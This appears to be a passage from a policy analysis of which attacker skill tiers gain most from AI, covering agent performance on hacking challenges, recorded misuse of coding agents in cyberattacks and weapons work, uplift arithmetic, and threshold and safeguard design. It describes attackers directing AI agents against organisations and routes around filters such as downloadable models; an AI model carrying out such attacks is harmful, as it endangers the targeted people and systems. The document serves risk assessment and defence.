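Delegation could remove this advantage. In one of the invented cases above, AI advice raised the less skilled user's chance of success from 12% to 29% and the more skilled user's from 54% to 88%. If both users instead give the job to an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, whoever instructs it, the less skilled user gains 78 percentage points over working without AI and the more skilled user gains 36. The less skilled user also has the larger ratio and odds ratio, because when everyone ends at the same level, whoever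 started lowest gains most on all three measures. Both users now have the same chance of success, so baseline expertise affects only how much each gains.

This depends on the agent doing equally well for everyone, which is what the evidence has to test.

### RAND's challenges, attempted by agents

In RAND's human trial, almost nobody completed the harder attack chains within the eight hours allowed, even with AI. Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of computer security in their prompts and stepped in only when a process froze.

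If novices and technical users could all get these results, both groups' success rates on the harder chains would rise from near zero to nearly 100%, so their gains would be about equal.

But the rerun had no new human participants, so it doesn't measure uplift. Researchers who already knew the challenges typed the prompts, and they could tell a frozen process from a slow one. A novice might wait an hour for a frozen process, or never get the agent running. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical users may find Claude Code daunting to install, though they point out that a chatbot can help with that. A new trial could measure how many novices get past these obstacles.

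The rerun also changed two things at once, since the models were newer and they worked as agents instead of chatbots. People using Opus 4.6 as a chatbot might also have done much better than the original participants. In at least one case, a model built on progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. Real attackers could benefit in the same way from a system that its owners had only partly repaired, but that run is a poor guide to the cost of starting from scratch.

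As in the human trial, nobody defended the targets. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need active defenders, although these are expensive and the results will depend on how good the defenders are. They also note that AI may be helping defenders, which tests of attack alone don't measure. Their conclusion that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems now or very soon seems reasonable, but the rerun provides much less evidence about organisations that watch their networks.

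### When the person slows the agent down

The live hacking competition that Tang and colleagues studied allows a closer comparison, because agents and people attempted the same 17 new challenges with the same models available. The best agent solved 12 of them without help. It scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost about $95.

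Many players were already delegating by pasting in the whole challenge. Typically, 23 seconds passed between the assistant suggesting a command and the player pasting back the result, and players rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. In effect, they were relaying commands and results between the model and the computer. An agent is faster because it runs the commands itself, and it can also write its own follow-up instructions, which many players did badly.

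The agent's own ability mattered a great deal. When Tang and colleagues replaced the best agent's model, Sonnet 4.5, with the weaker Haiku 3.5, its score fell from 4,900 to 1,100. The software around the model mattered too. With Sonnet 4.5, the four agent programs they tested solved between 3 and 12 challenges. Choosing the right program could therefore matter more than knowing about security, but the choice need not take much skill, since Claude Code, a widely used general-purpose tool, solved 11.

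Expert guidance still helped. The best agent's developers worked alongside it on the five challenges it had failed and solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700, enough for first place. In one of these challenges, the agent had used its whole budget trying to launch a program that needed a display on a machine without one. A person experienced in reverse engineering told it to examine the code instead. This shows that experts can help by noticing that an agent is stuck and knowing what else to try, but not how much they would add in general, because there were only two extra solves and the developers already knew which challenges the agent had failed.

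### The skill that remains

Ordinary use of agents suggests that expertise still matters. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. A Claude model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale. The figures below compare sessions with similar users, kinds of work and estimated value.

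| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the difference is between novices and intermediate users, and experts did only slightly better than intermediate users. Knowledge of the problem also seems to matter more than knowledge of programming. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software jobs showed firm evidence of success, compared with 29% of those by people in other jobs.

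These figures don't estimate uplift, because nobody knows how often the same people would have succeeded without the agent. The ratings may also exaggerate the effect of expertise. The model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that goes badly for other reasons may make its user look like a novice. Experts may also be more likely to run tests, which would make an ordinary success count as a firmly evidenced one.

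Even so, the gap is large enough to need explaining, given RAND's finding that prompts without any expertise were enough. The most likely explanation is that the organisers of a capture-the-flag challenge do much of the user's job. They choose the target and guarantee that a solution exists, and finding the hidden text proves that the attack worked. In most real work, the user has to decide what is worth doing and judge whether it has been done.

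Some attacks are more like the competition than like ordinary work. An attacker who wants to steal customer records doesn't need much training to tell a customer database from an empty folder. Someone trying to stay hidden in a network for months will find it much harder to check whether they are succeeding, because nothing visible happens while they stay hidden.

A novice may also learn to make these decisions by working with an agent. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one newcomer to hacking competitions who used an agent, and compared the results with those from a national competition. The newcomer gained knowledge and confidence and could take part in planning early on. This was only one person, so we can't tell how common the experience is.

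### Work that needs hands

An agent can do most of a cyberattack by itself, because both the tools and the target are computers. In biology, it can take over the reading, design and planning. Models working alone already beat novices using AI on many written tests. But a person usually still has to do the laboratory work. In Active Site's trial, more than half of the people who chose workable components failed to complete the cloning task.

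Delegating the task to an agent can therefore remove differences in planning but not in laboratory skill. In the earlier hypothetical example, the less skilled user had only a 30% chance of success even with a perfect answer. The remaining gap would close if the agent could also control laboratory equipment, which is why one route to OpenAI's Critical level for biology involves no human.

Weapons engineering has a similar limit. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group in Yemen that used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. The group already had hardware and relevant expertise. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. Even in fraud, some jobs still need a person. A company in China used Claude to run thousands of fake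 dating profiles but hired people for live video calls.

### Recorded attacks

Delegation has become much more common in reported cyberattacks. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to mid-November 2026 in which attackers used AI or may credibly have used it. The AI ran 25 of them on its own and was partly autonomous in another 67. These two groups made up 16% of the attacks listed for 2025 and 45% of those listed for 2026. The tracker counts published reports, so some of the increase could come from investigators looking harder for agents. MIT warns of sampling bias in its own incident tracker because reporting is voluntary.

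According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 described fully autonomous attacks as limited because agents lost track of their progress and failed to recover from simple errors. That assessment is now out of date. In November, Google reported what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The attack was fast but left conspicuous traces, a weakness that tests without defenders would miss. The tracker's 25 cases suggest that whether an attack counts as "fully automated" depends on the definition used.

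One attacker comes close to the novice that capability thresholds describe. Researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server used by this person, who had breached 14 companies with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the attacker often typed only vague requests, and the agent found the weaknesses, wrote the code and collected the data. The attacker remained a beginner in other ways, and Fadilpašić's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (2026) notes that they left serious flaws in their own work.

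Compared with RAND's rerun, this is better evidence that delegation works for an unskilled person against real organisations. It can't show how often delegation works, because people who tried the same thing and failed would rarely leave 1,000 sessions for researchers to find. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of attackers' AI use by the security company Cisco Talos, found instead that an attacker's skill largely determines how effectively they can use AI. Both findings could be right if an agent is enough for weakly protected targets and skill matters for the rest.

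### Fewer people or less skill

In its threat report, Anthropic concludes that AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state-backed teams and individuals. The report describes a political activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator, all of whom ran campaigns against many victims. Anthropic writes that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. The activist, apparently working alone, broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. None of the operations relied on an entirely new technique, and the main change was that agents did work that used to take a team.

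The cases in the report support the claim that an attack on this scale no longer requires many attackers. That is narrower than one of the report's headings, "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Some of the people involved clearly had relevant skills. Two members of a group that targeted about fifty organisations were computing undergraduates, and one of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive security. They were at least technical users, as the term is used here. The activist built specialised tools with Claude's help, but Anthropic doesn't establish what this person could have done before.

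People also kept some planning decisions for themselves, including which targets to attack, how to make money from the results and whether the stolen material was any good. In several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step. Users of Claude Code also mostly kept the planning decisions.

Saving labour may help experts most. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that AI will affect cyber operations mainly by relieving the shortage of expert capacity. Suppose agents let a novice who could not carry out an attack before carry out one a week, and let an expert who managed one a week supervise ten. The expert gains nine attacks a week and the novice gains one. A trial that gave everyone a single target would show a larger gain for the novice because it would not measure the increase in the expert's output.

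### Biology cases involving scientists

Anthropic's five biology cases all involved working scientists, and the company does not claim that any of them intended harm. It withheld the names of their institutions and countries. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic did not know whether one project, planned for a military institute, was meant to produce a weapon. Anthropic does not treat the cases as evidence that threats aided by Claude are imminent.

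The amount of help varied widely. In one case, older and weaker models gave mainly clerical help over several weeks. In another, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The application described existing access to a high-containment laboratory, so the scientist already had the means to do the work that the agent could not.

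Anthropic's choice of cases and its safeguards could explain why no novices appear, so their absence doesn't show that AI helps trained biologists more. Anthropic chose cases in which the purpose was hard to judge, and it regards open statements of harmful intent as a sign of an unsophisticated user. Its safeguards also aim to stop novices from getting help with known weapons. A separate search was likely to find researchers because it covered research institutions. It examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

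### Why misuse records can't measure uplift

The largest collection of cases with skill ratings is in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which gives a risk score from 0 to 100 to each of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Part of the score is technical sophistication, which Claude grades from the user's prompts and use of tools. This grade correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The least skilled users used about 16 attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

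Guru and colleagues conclude that an attacker's skill only weakly predicts how much uplift AI gives them. Their data can't show this because there is no control group. Suppose a novice with AI breaches 5 organisations and an expert with AI breaches 20. If the novice would have breached none without AI and the expert 18, AI added 5 breaches for the novice and 2 for the expert. If the expert would have breached only 2 without AI, AI added 18 for the expert. The company sees the same 5 and 20 in both cases. The risk score doesn't solve this problem, because it measures how concerning a case is, not whether the attack succeeded or what AI added to it.

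The records also include only people whom Anthropic caught. If 500 novices and 500 experts misuse a model, and the company detects 20% of the novices but 5% of the experts, it will find 100 novices and 25 experts. Novices would make up 80% of the cases but only half of the attackers. Guru and colleagues further narrowed their sample to accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques. A low-skilled user who tried two things and gave up was probably less likely to qualify. Leaving out such people would make the remaining low-skilled users look more capable, which could partly explain why the gap between 16 and 20 techniques is small.

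Prompts are a poor guide to baseline expertise when an agent does the work. Graders can underrate an expert who types a short, lazy request and overrate a beginner whose agent chooses advanced tools. The expertise of the attacker who breached 14 companies may also have been misjudged, though 1,000 sessions and careless mistakes are stronger evidence than a few prompts would be. Grading errors also make measured correlations weaker than the true ones. If only 40% of the variation in the grades reflected real skill, a true correlation of 0.45 would appear as about 0.28.

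Guru and colleagues think the most dangerous attackers now stand out for the software they build around a model, which lets it link the stages of an attack. Their example is a state-sponsored group, disrupted in November 2025, that received the maximum risk score although it used only 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk users. Building such software takes skill, but people without that skill may be able to use a copy. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that anyone could download programs that reproduced much of it.

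The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second. More capable agents or attackers' use of AI for later stages of their operations could explain the rise. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed, and the records don't show how much each factor contributed.

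## Which actor tier a capability threshold should target

Developers have had to choose which attackers their thresholds describe without knowing which users gain most from AI. Better trials would help but wouldn't settle the choice, because the danger from a tier also depends on how many of its members try to cause harm and how much harm each one does when they succeed.

### The case for novices

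The argument for targeting novices has three premises. Novices far outnumber experts, lack of skill stops most novices from attacking, and AI supplies skill. If all three are true, AI removes the main obstacle for the largest group of possible attackers.

Novices outnumber experts. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, examined a scenario in which up to five people, without the backing of an organisation or state, make a known virus and start an epidemic. The paper estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have both a PhD in laboratory biology and enough money to try. About 20 million have the money and a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and 200 million others have the money but no such degree.

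But only people who would try matter here, and the PhDs may be more likely to try. They are more aware that the option exists, and people who expect to succeed are more willing to start. Righetti's best guess is that 0.3 in every million PhDs would spend at least a month on such a project in a given year, compared with 0.03 per million science graduates and 0.01 per million others. That implies about 0.045 attempts a year by PhDs, 0.6 by science graduates and 2 by everyone else. Everyone else outnumbers the PhDs by more than 1,300 to 1 but would make only about 44 times as many attempts. The first premise therefore holds, but more weakly than the population figures suggest.

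The second premise is harder to assess. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because the technology is hard to use, and that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology became widely available. Its author admits that the essay's breakdown of the risk relies on "vibes and heuristics". Other explanations fit the historical record too. Most terrorists don't want to kill indiscriminately, and easier methods are available to those who do.

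Many people would also give up. Righetti estimates from past plots and a survey of forecasters that about a third of those who spend a month on such a project would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. In the survey, science graduates willing to work for at least six months account for about 85% of that group's expected successes. Few people are that persistent, so AI that made them only somewhat more capable would change little. To have a large effect, AI would have to shorten the work enough for impatient people to finish it. RAND's cyber trial suggests that chatbots give novices onboarding uplift, which might keep some of these people going.

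Jia and colleagues think biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on a lack of laboratory experience to stop attackers. They point out that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. If so many people can learn the basic skills, anyone who wants to cause harm and hasn't learned them may lack patience or commitment more than ability. That weakens the second premise, but novices could still pose a risk, because AI could also persuade more people to start a project by making it look more achievable.

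The third premise is close to true for cyberattacks on weakly protected targets, where an agent can carry out most of the attack. In biology, AI has greatly improved novices' written answers, but the one large laboratory trial found no clear rise in the share of novices who completed its core tasks.

Novices can gain a lot in relative terms and still fail, which is a common objection to focusing on them. If AI raises a person's chance of success from 0.001% to 0.01%, success becomes ten times as likely, yet 9,999 out of 10,000 such people will fail. This is a good reason to distrust the ratio on its own, but novices still matter because with enough attempts even a tiny chance produces some successes. Failed attempts also give the police more opportunities to notice. Two studies that Righetti cites found that 21% and 26% of lone attackers had shared specific details of their plans beforehand.

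### How the number of steps changes the answer

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a mathematical model to compare the risk from many weak attackers with the risk from a few strong ones. The model treats an attack as a chain of independent steps. An attacker's chance of success at each step rises along an S-shaped curve with their power, meaning roughly their skill and resources. The number of attackers falls steeply as power increases.

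To illustrate the model, suppose 10,000 weak attackers each have a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, and 10 strong attackers each have a 90% chance. Each attacker tries once.

| Steps in the attack | Expected successes, weak attackers | Expected successes, strong attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |

Weak attackers account for most successful attacks that have up to three steps, and strong attackers account for most that have four or more. Sandberg and Nelson's full model shows the same pattern. A powerful actor would be the likely source of a biological attack or accident, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But weak actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

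AI agents can do some steps of an attack for the user, leaving fewer for the user to complete. In an invented example, removing one step from a four-step attack adds 9 successes by weak attackers and 0.7 by strong ones, while removing one from a six-step attack adds 0.09 by weak attackers and 0.6 by strong ones. So the tier that matters most can change as models take over more of the work, and a threshold that names only one tier may go out of date even if the same people want to cause harm.

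If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one does most to limit who can succeed. *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (Montague, 2023) argues that, for a new biological agent capable of global catastrophe, testing how the agent would spread in the real world is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the steps before it. On this view, only a well-resourced programme that intended harm could succeed, and AI wouldn't help much because the missing information has to come from outside the laboratory. Governments should then look for the traces such programmes leave, instead of trying to control access for huge numbers of small laboratories.

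Montague's figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the argument covers only new agents with very severe consequences. The argument supports describing a highly capable attacker in a threshold for novel weapons, such as Anthropic's CB-2. It does not show that less capable people would fail with known weapons, which CB-1 and OpenAI's High level cover.

### The case for technical users and experts

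People with training start closer to success. Someone missing one part of a project needs much less help than someone missing nine, and the same help most increases a person's chance of passing a fixed bar when they start just below it. Trained people can also recognise more of the model's mistakes.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a group that had money and intent but was held back by particular gaps in its knowledge. Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, and notes that it failed several times to make biological agents before turning to a chemical weapon. A model that filled a few gaps for a group like this could be more dangerous than one that taught basic techniques to thousands of people who would soon lose interest.

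Each success by an expert might also do more harm, because experts may choose a more effective plan or develop something new. Righetti assumes that a released virus would have a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, whichever of the three groups released it. But when six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates, the median expert and the median superforecaster both thought the chance varied with the attacker's training.

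Critics of novice trials also argue that these trials reveal danger late. Suppose an expert lacks one unit of the skill a project requires, a technical user lacks three and a novice lacks eight. If AI supplies one more unit each year, the expert can succeed after one year, the technical user after three and the novice after eight. A developer that tested only novices would not detect the danger until seven years after the expert could succeed. A null result with novices is therefore little evidence that more skilled users pose no danger.

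This argument works if AI improves gradually and the user still has to supply whatever the model lacks. It is weaker if an agent takes over the whole task, because all three users could then succeed at once. By April 2026, agents could complete the attack chains that almost no one had completed in RAND's human trial a few months earlier. If novices can use those agents as well as the researchers did, a warning from experts would have come only months ahead. In laboratory biology, where people still do the work by hand, the warning is likely to come earlier.

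There are also few experts, and some could succeed without AI. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher working for the US government, was solely responsible for the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The case shows that an expert insider can be dangerous, but a chatbot would probably have given Ivins little uplift.

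By Righetti's estimate, only about 20% of laboratory biology PhDs could make a known virus unaided in the time they would be willing to spend trying, so AI could make a difference to most of them. At this level, trained biologists working outside their speciality are probably a greater concern than leading specialists who need no help.

A focus on individuals of any skill can also leave out organised groups. Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that the companies and institutions working on AI safety concentrate too much on a lone attacker with a virus, which leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". They add that chemical weapons and explosives involve different technical steps, so a test about viruses can't stand in for tests of those weapons. Their argument means that a model isn't shown to be safe in the hands of a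 team just because one person working alone does poorly with it, though it doesn't show that states gain more from AI than individuals do.

### Counting added successes

A simple calculation brings these arguments together. If the number of attempts stays the same,

added successes = number who try × (success rate with AI − success rate without AI)

All the figures in this example are invented.

| Tier | Number who try | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Points gained | Added successes |
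|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 10 | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| Technical users | 100 | 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Experts | 5 | 30% | 35% | 1.17 | 5 | 0.25 |

The tier to target depends on the measure used. Novices have the largest proportional increase in success rate, experts have the largest increase in percentage points, and technical users add the most successes in total. An uplift trial can estimate the first two, but the third also depends on how many people would try, which no trial can estimate.

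Novices would add more danger than technical users if their success rate rose by more than 0.02 percentage points, because 10,000 × 0.02% = 2. No practical trial could detect so small a rise. If nobody in a group of n people succeeds, researchers can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 3/n. For 150 novices that is 2%, a hundred times too high. Ruling out rates above 0.02% would take 15,000 novices who all used AI and all failed. So even if no novices succeed, a trial of practical size can't show that they add less danger than technical users. Researchers have to measure success on easier individual steps and estimate the rest.

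The next step is to weight each success by its harm. Suppose a novice's success does 1 unit of harm, a technical user's 2 and an expert's 20. The added harm is then 0.9 units from novices, 4 from technical users and 5 from experts. Experts add more harm than technical users whenever an expert's success does more than eight times as much harm as a technical user's.

Experts who would have succeeded anyway can still matter, because AI might make their attacks worse. A fuller version of the calculation allows everything to change:

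added harm = (attempts × success rate × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)

If AI also raises the harm of each expert success from 20 units to 24, the experts' added harm rises from 5 units to 5 × 35% × 24 − 5 × 30% × 20 = 12. Of those 7 additional units, 6 come from attacks that would have succeeded without AI.

AI can also change the number of attempts. If it makes an attack look achievable and twice as many novices try, they add 1.9 successes, almost as many as the technical users. If software agents let each of the five experts make ten attempts instead of one, the experts add 16 successes. Such an increase in attempts is more plausible for cyberattacks, where an attempt can cost a few dollars, than for laboratory work.

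### The same calculation for real groups

Righetti did a calculation of this kind with estimates for real groups. It assumes that a hypothetical randomised trial finds AI lets an extra 10 percentage points of science graduates make a known virus in a laboratory within three months, and that AI also helps them write attack plans that a panel of judges would rate as satisfactory. The last two rows below are calculated from the others.

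| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Of those, could also overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, without AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
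| Would try in a given year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |
| Share of the danger without AI | 74% | 19% | 6% |
| Share of the danger that AI adds | 12% | 67% | 20% |

Without AI, biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the danger, although they are the smallest group. But science graduates account for two-thirds of the danger that AI adds. Even if AI let every PhD make the virus, the PhDs would add less danger than the science graduates do in this scenario. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, before any safeguards. The median subject expert among the reviewers expected a smaller rise, from 0.2% to 0.6%.

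Science graduates are mostly technical users, so the scenario supports targeting the kind of person OpenAI and Anthropic already describe in their lower biology thresholds. It gives much less support for testing people with no scientific training.

The result depends heavily on the assumed gain of 10 points. If AI doubles the PhDs' success rate and nobody becomes more willing to try, science graduates add more danger than PhDs only if their success rate rises by more than about 4 points. Active Site's trial, in which most participants were undergraduates, can't show whether the models of 2025 produced a gain that large, because its interval for the core tasks ran from about −10 to 7 points. Its tasks also differed from the whole project in the scenario.

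The willingness of PhDs to try is even less certain. Righetti's 90% range runs from 0.03 to 3 per million, and at the top of that range the PhDs would add nearly twice as much danger as the science graduates. The effects of ability and willingness also multiply. If AI raised only the science graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If it raised only their willingness, to 1 per million, the figure would stay below 33,000. If it raised both, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year.

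### Three ways to set a threshold

A developer could set one threshold at the lowest tier, set a separate threshold for each tier, or set a limit on added harm and calculate which tier matters most.

| Design | Trials needed | Safeguards that fit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at the lowest tier | Novices or technical users, with and without AI | Filters for all users | Warns late about more skilled users |
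| A threshold for each tier | A controlled trial at every tier | Filters first, then vetted access for specialists | Expert trials are slow and small |
| A limit on added harm | The same trials, plus estimates of attempts and harm | Those aimed at the tier that adds most | The estimates are very uncertain |

A single threshold at the lowest tier is the easiest to test, because participants are easy to find, but developers have to define the tier carefully. To leave out people with no skill as well as those with medium or high skill, Gupta and colleagues required their biology participants to have taken at least one college course in microbiology or a similar subject and excluded anyone who had completed a degree in the life sciences. This makes the result clear, but it applies only to people at that skill level. A trained biologist might gain far more from the same model.

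This design also stops being useful once a model has passed the threshold, because further improvements trigger nothing unless there is another threshold. OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models have already passed the threshold for known biological weapons.

Separate thresholds avoid this problem, and some developers already vary the tier. Amazon's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, describes a non-expert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but a "moderately skilled actor" for cyberattacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists another framework's critical cyber level, which a model can reach either by helping low-skilled people exploit major flaws or by enabling well-resourced experts to attack hardened targets in new ways. An either-or rule like this is sensible because a developer doesn't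 have to decide in advance which group is more dangerous.

This requires an extra trial for each tier. A crossover trial would reduce the number of experts needed. Gupta and colleagues used a related design, in which some participants wrote an attack plan without AI on the first day and revised it with AI on the second. Revising is closer to what an expert would do, since experts usually arrive with a plan of their own. But nobody in that study revised a plan without AI, so the measured improvement includes whatever people would have gained from a second day's work. A trial with experts would need a comparison group that revised its plans without AI.

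Separate thresholds can also miss danger that is spread across tiers. Suppose each tier's threshold is one added success, and AI adds 0.9 successes each for novices, technical users and experts. No threshold is reached, although AI has added 2.7 successes in total.

A limit on total added harm would catch this. Google's cyber threshold comes closest, since it is based on added expected harm. Righetti shows how a developer could turn such a limit into a trial result. A gain of 10 points among science graduates, together with satisfactory attack plans, implies about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. That is far more specific than the term "material uplift" in Amazon's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends replacing with a number.

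Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer. A company that wanted to release a model could choose a low estimate of how many people would try, and nobody could prove it wrong. Governments may have better information about attempts, but much of it is secret. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which officials and company staff with security clearance would combine classified intelligence with the companies' data on suspicious users.

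For now, separate thresholds seem most practical, with the harm calculation used to check where to set them. The trials matter most for technical users and for PhD-level biologists working outside their speciality, because plausible estimates could rank either group first. Before running a trial, a developer should decide what result would trigger each threshold. It should also publish its assumptions about attempts and harm so that others can see how much the decision depends on them.

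### Which safeguards fit which tier

The choice of tier also affects which safeguards make sense. Filters that block dangerous requests from everyone suit novices and most technical users, because a developer can't interview millions of people to find the few who mean harm, and most users never need the blocked information.

Specialists' legitimate questions can look just like dangerous ones. Suppose 100 of a model's 100 million users want help with a weapon, and 10,000 are specialists with a legitimate need for sensitive answers. A filter that blocks 95% of dangerous-looking requests, whoever makes them, would stop about 95 of the attackers but also block 95% of the specialists' legitimate requests.

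Vetted access can give specialists those answers back. The developer checks who they are, where they work and why they need the information, then relaxes the filters for them alone, much as Anthropic did when it gave Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners. If vetting misses one attacker among the 10,000 specialists, that person regains the model's full help. If each successful attack does enough harm, that one person could add more risk than many of the novices whom the filter stops. Vetting can also fail when it matters most. Ivins would probably have passed, because he had a government job and access to secure laboratories. Developers therefore need to keep monitoring approved users and limit each of them to the help their work requires.

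Technical users fall between beginners and experts. There are too many to vet individually, and some know enough to make a dangerous question sound like ordinary research. Developers therefore have to rely mostly on filters, and they should test those filters against people with this level of training as well as complete beginners, because a filter that stops a clumsy request may miss a well-informed one.

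Whether a safeguard will hold depends partly on an attacker's skill with AI, not just their skill in the subject. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which concerns models that anyone can download, rates skill with AI as a separate attribute. Its scale runs from people who only type prompts, through those who run a model on their own computers, to those who alter the model itself. Filters and vetting on a company's service can't restrain someone who runs a downloaded copy. A biology novice who is good with AI could therefore get past safeguards that stop a biologist who isn't. Removing dangerous material from the training data suits downloadable models better, because the protection is part of the model, though a determined user may be able to train some of the knowledge back in.

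Some of the best safeguards against less skilled attackers lie outside AI. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* recommends that companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and that governments spend more on intelligence and on disrupting plots, alongside better safeguards on AI models. Screening makes an attack harder whichever model the attacker uses. It would do less to stop a state programme that can make its own materials. Montague's advice to look for large programmes is more useful in that case.
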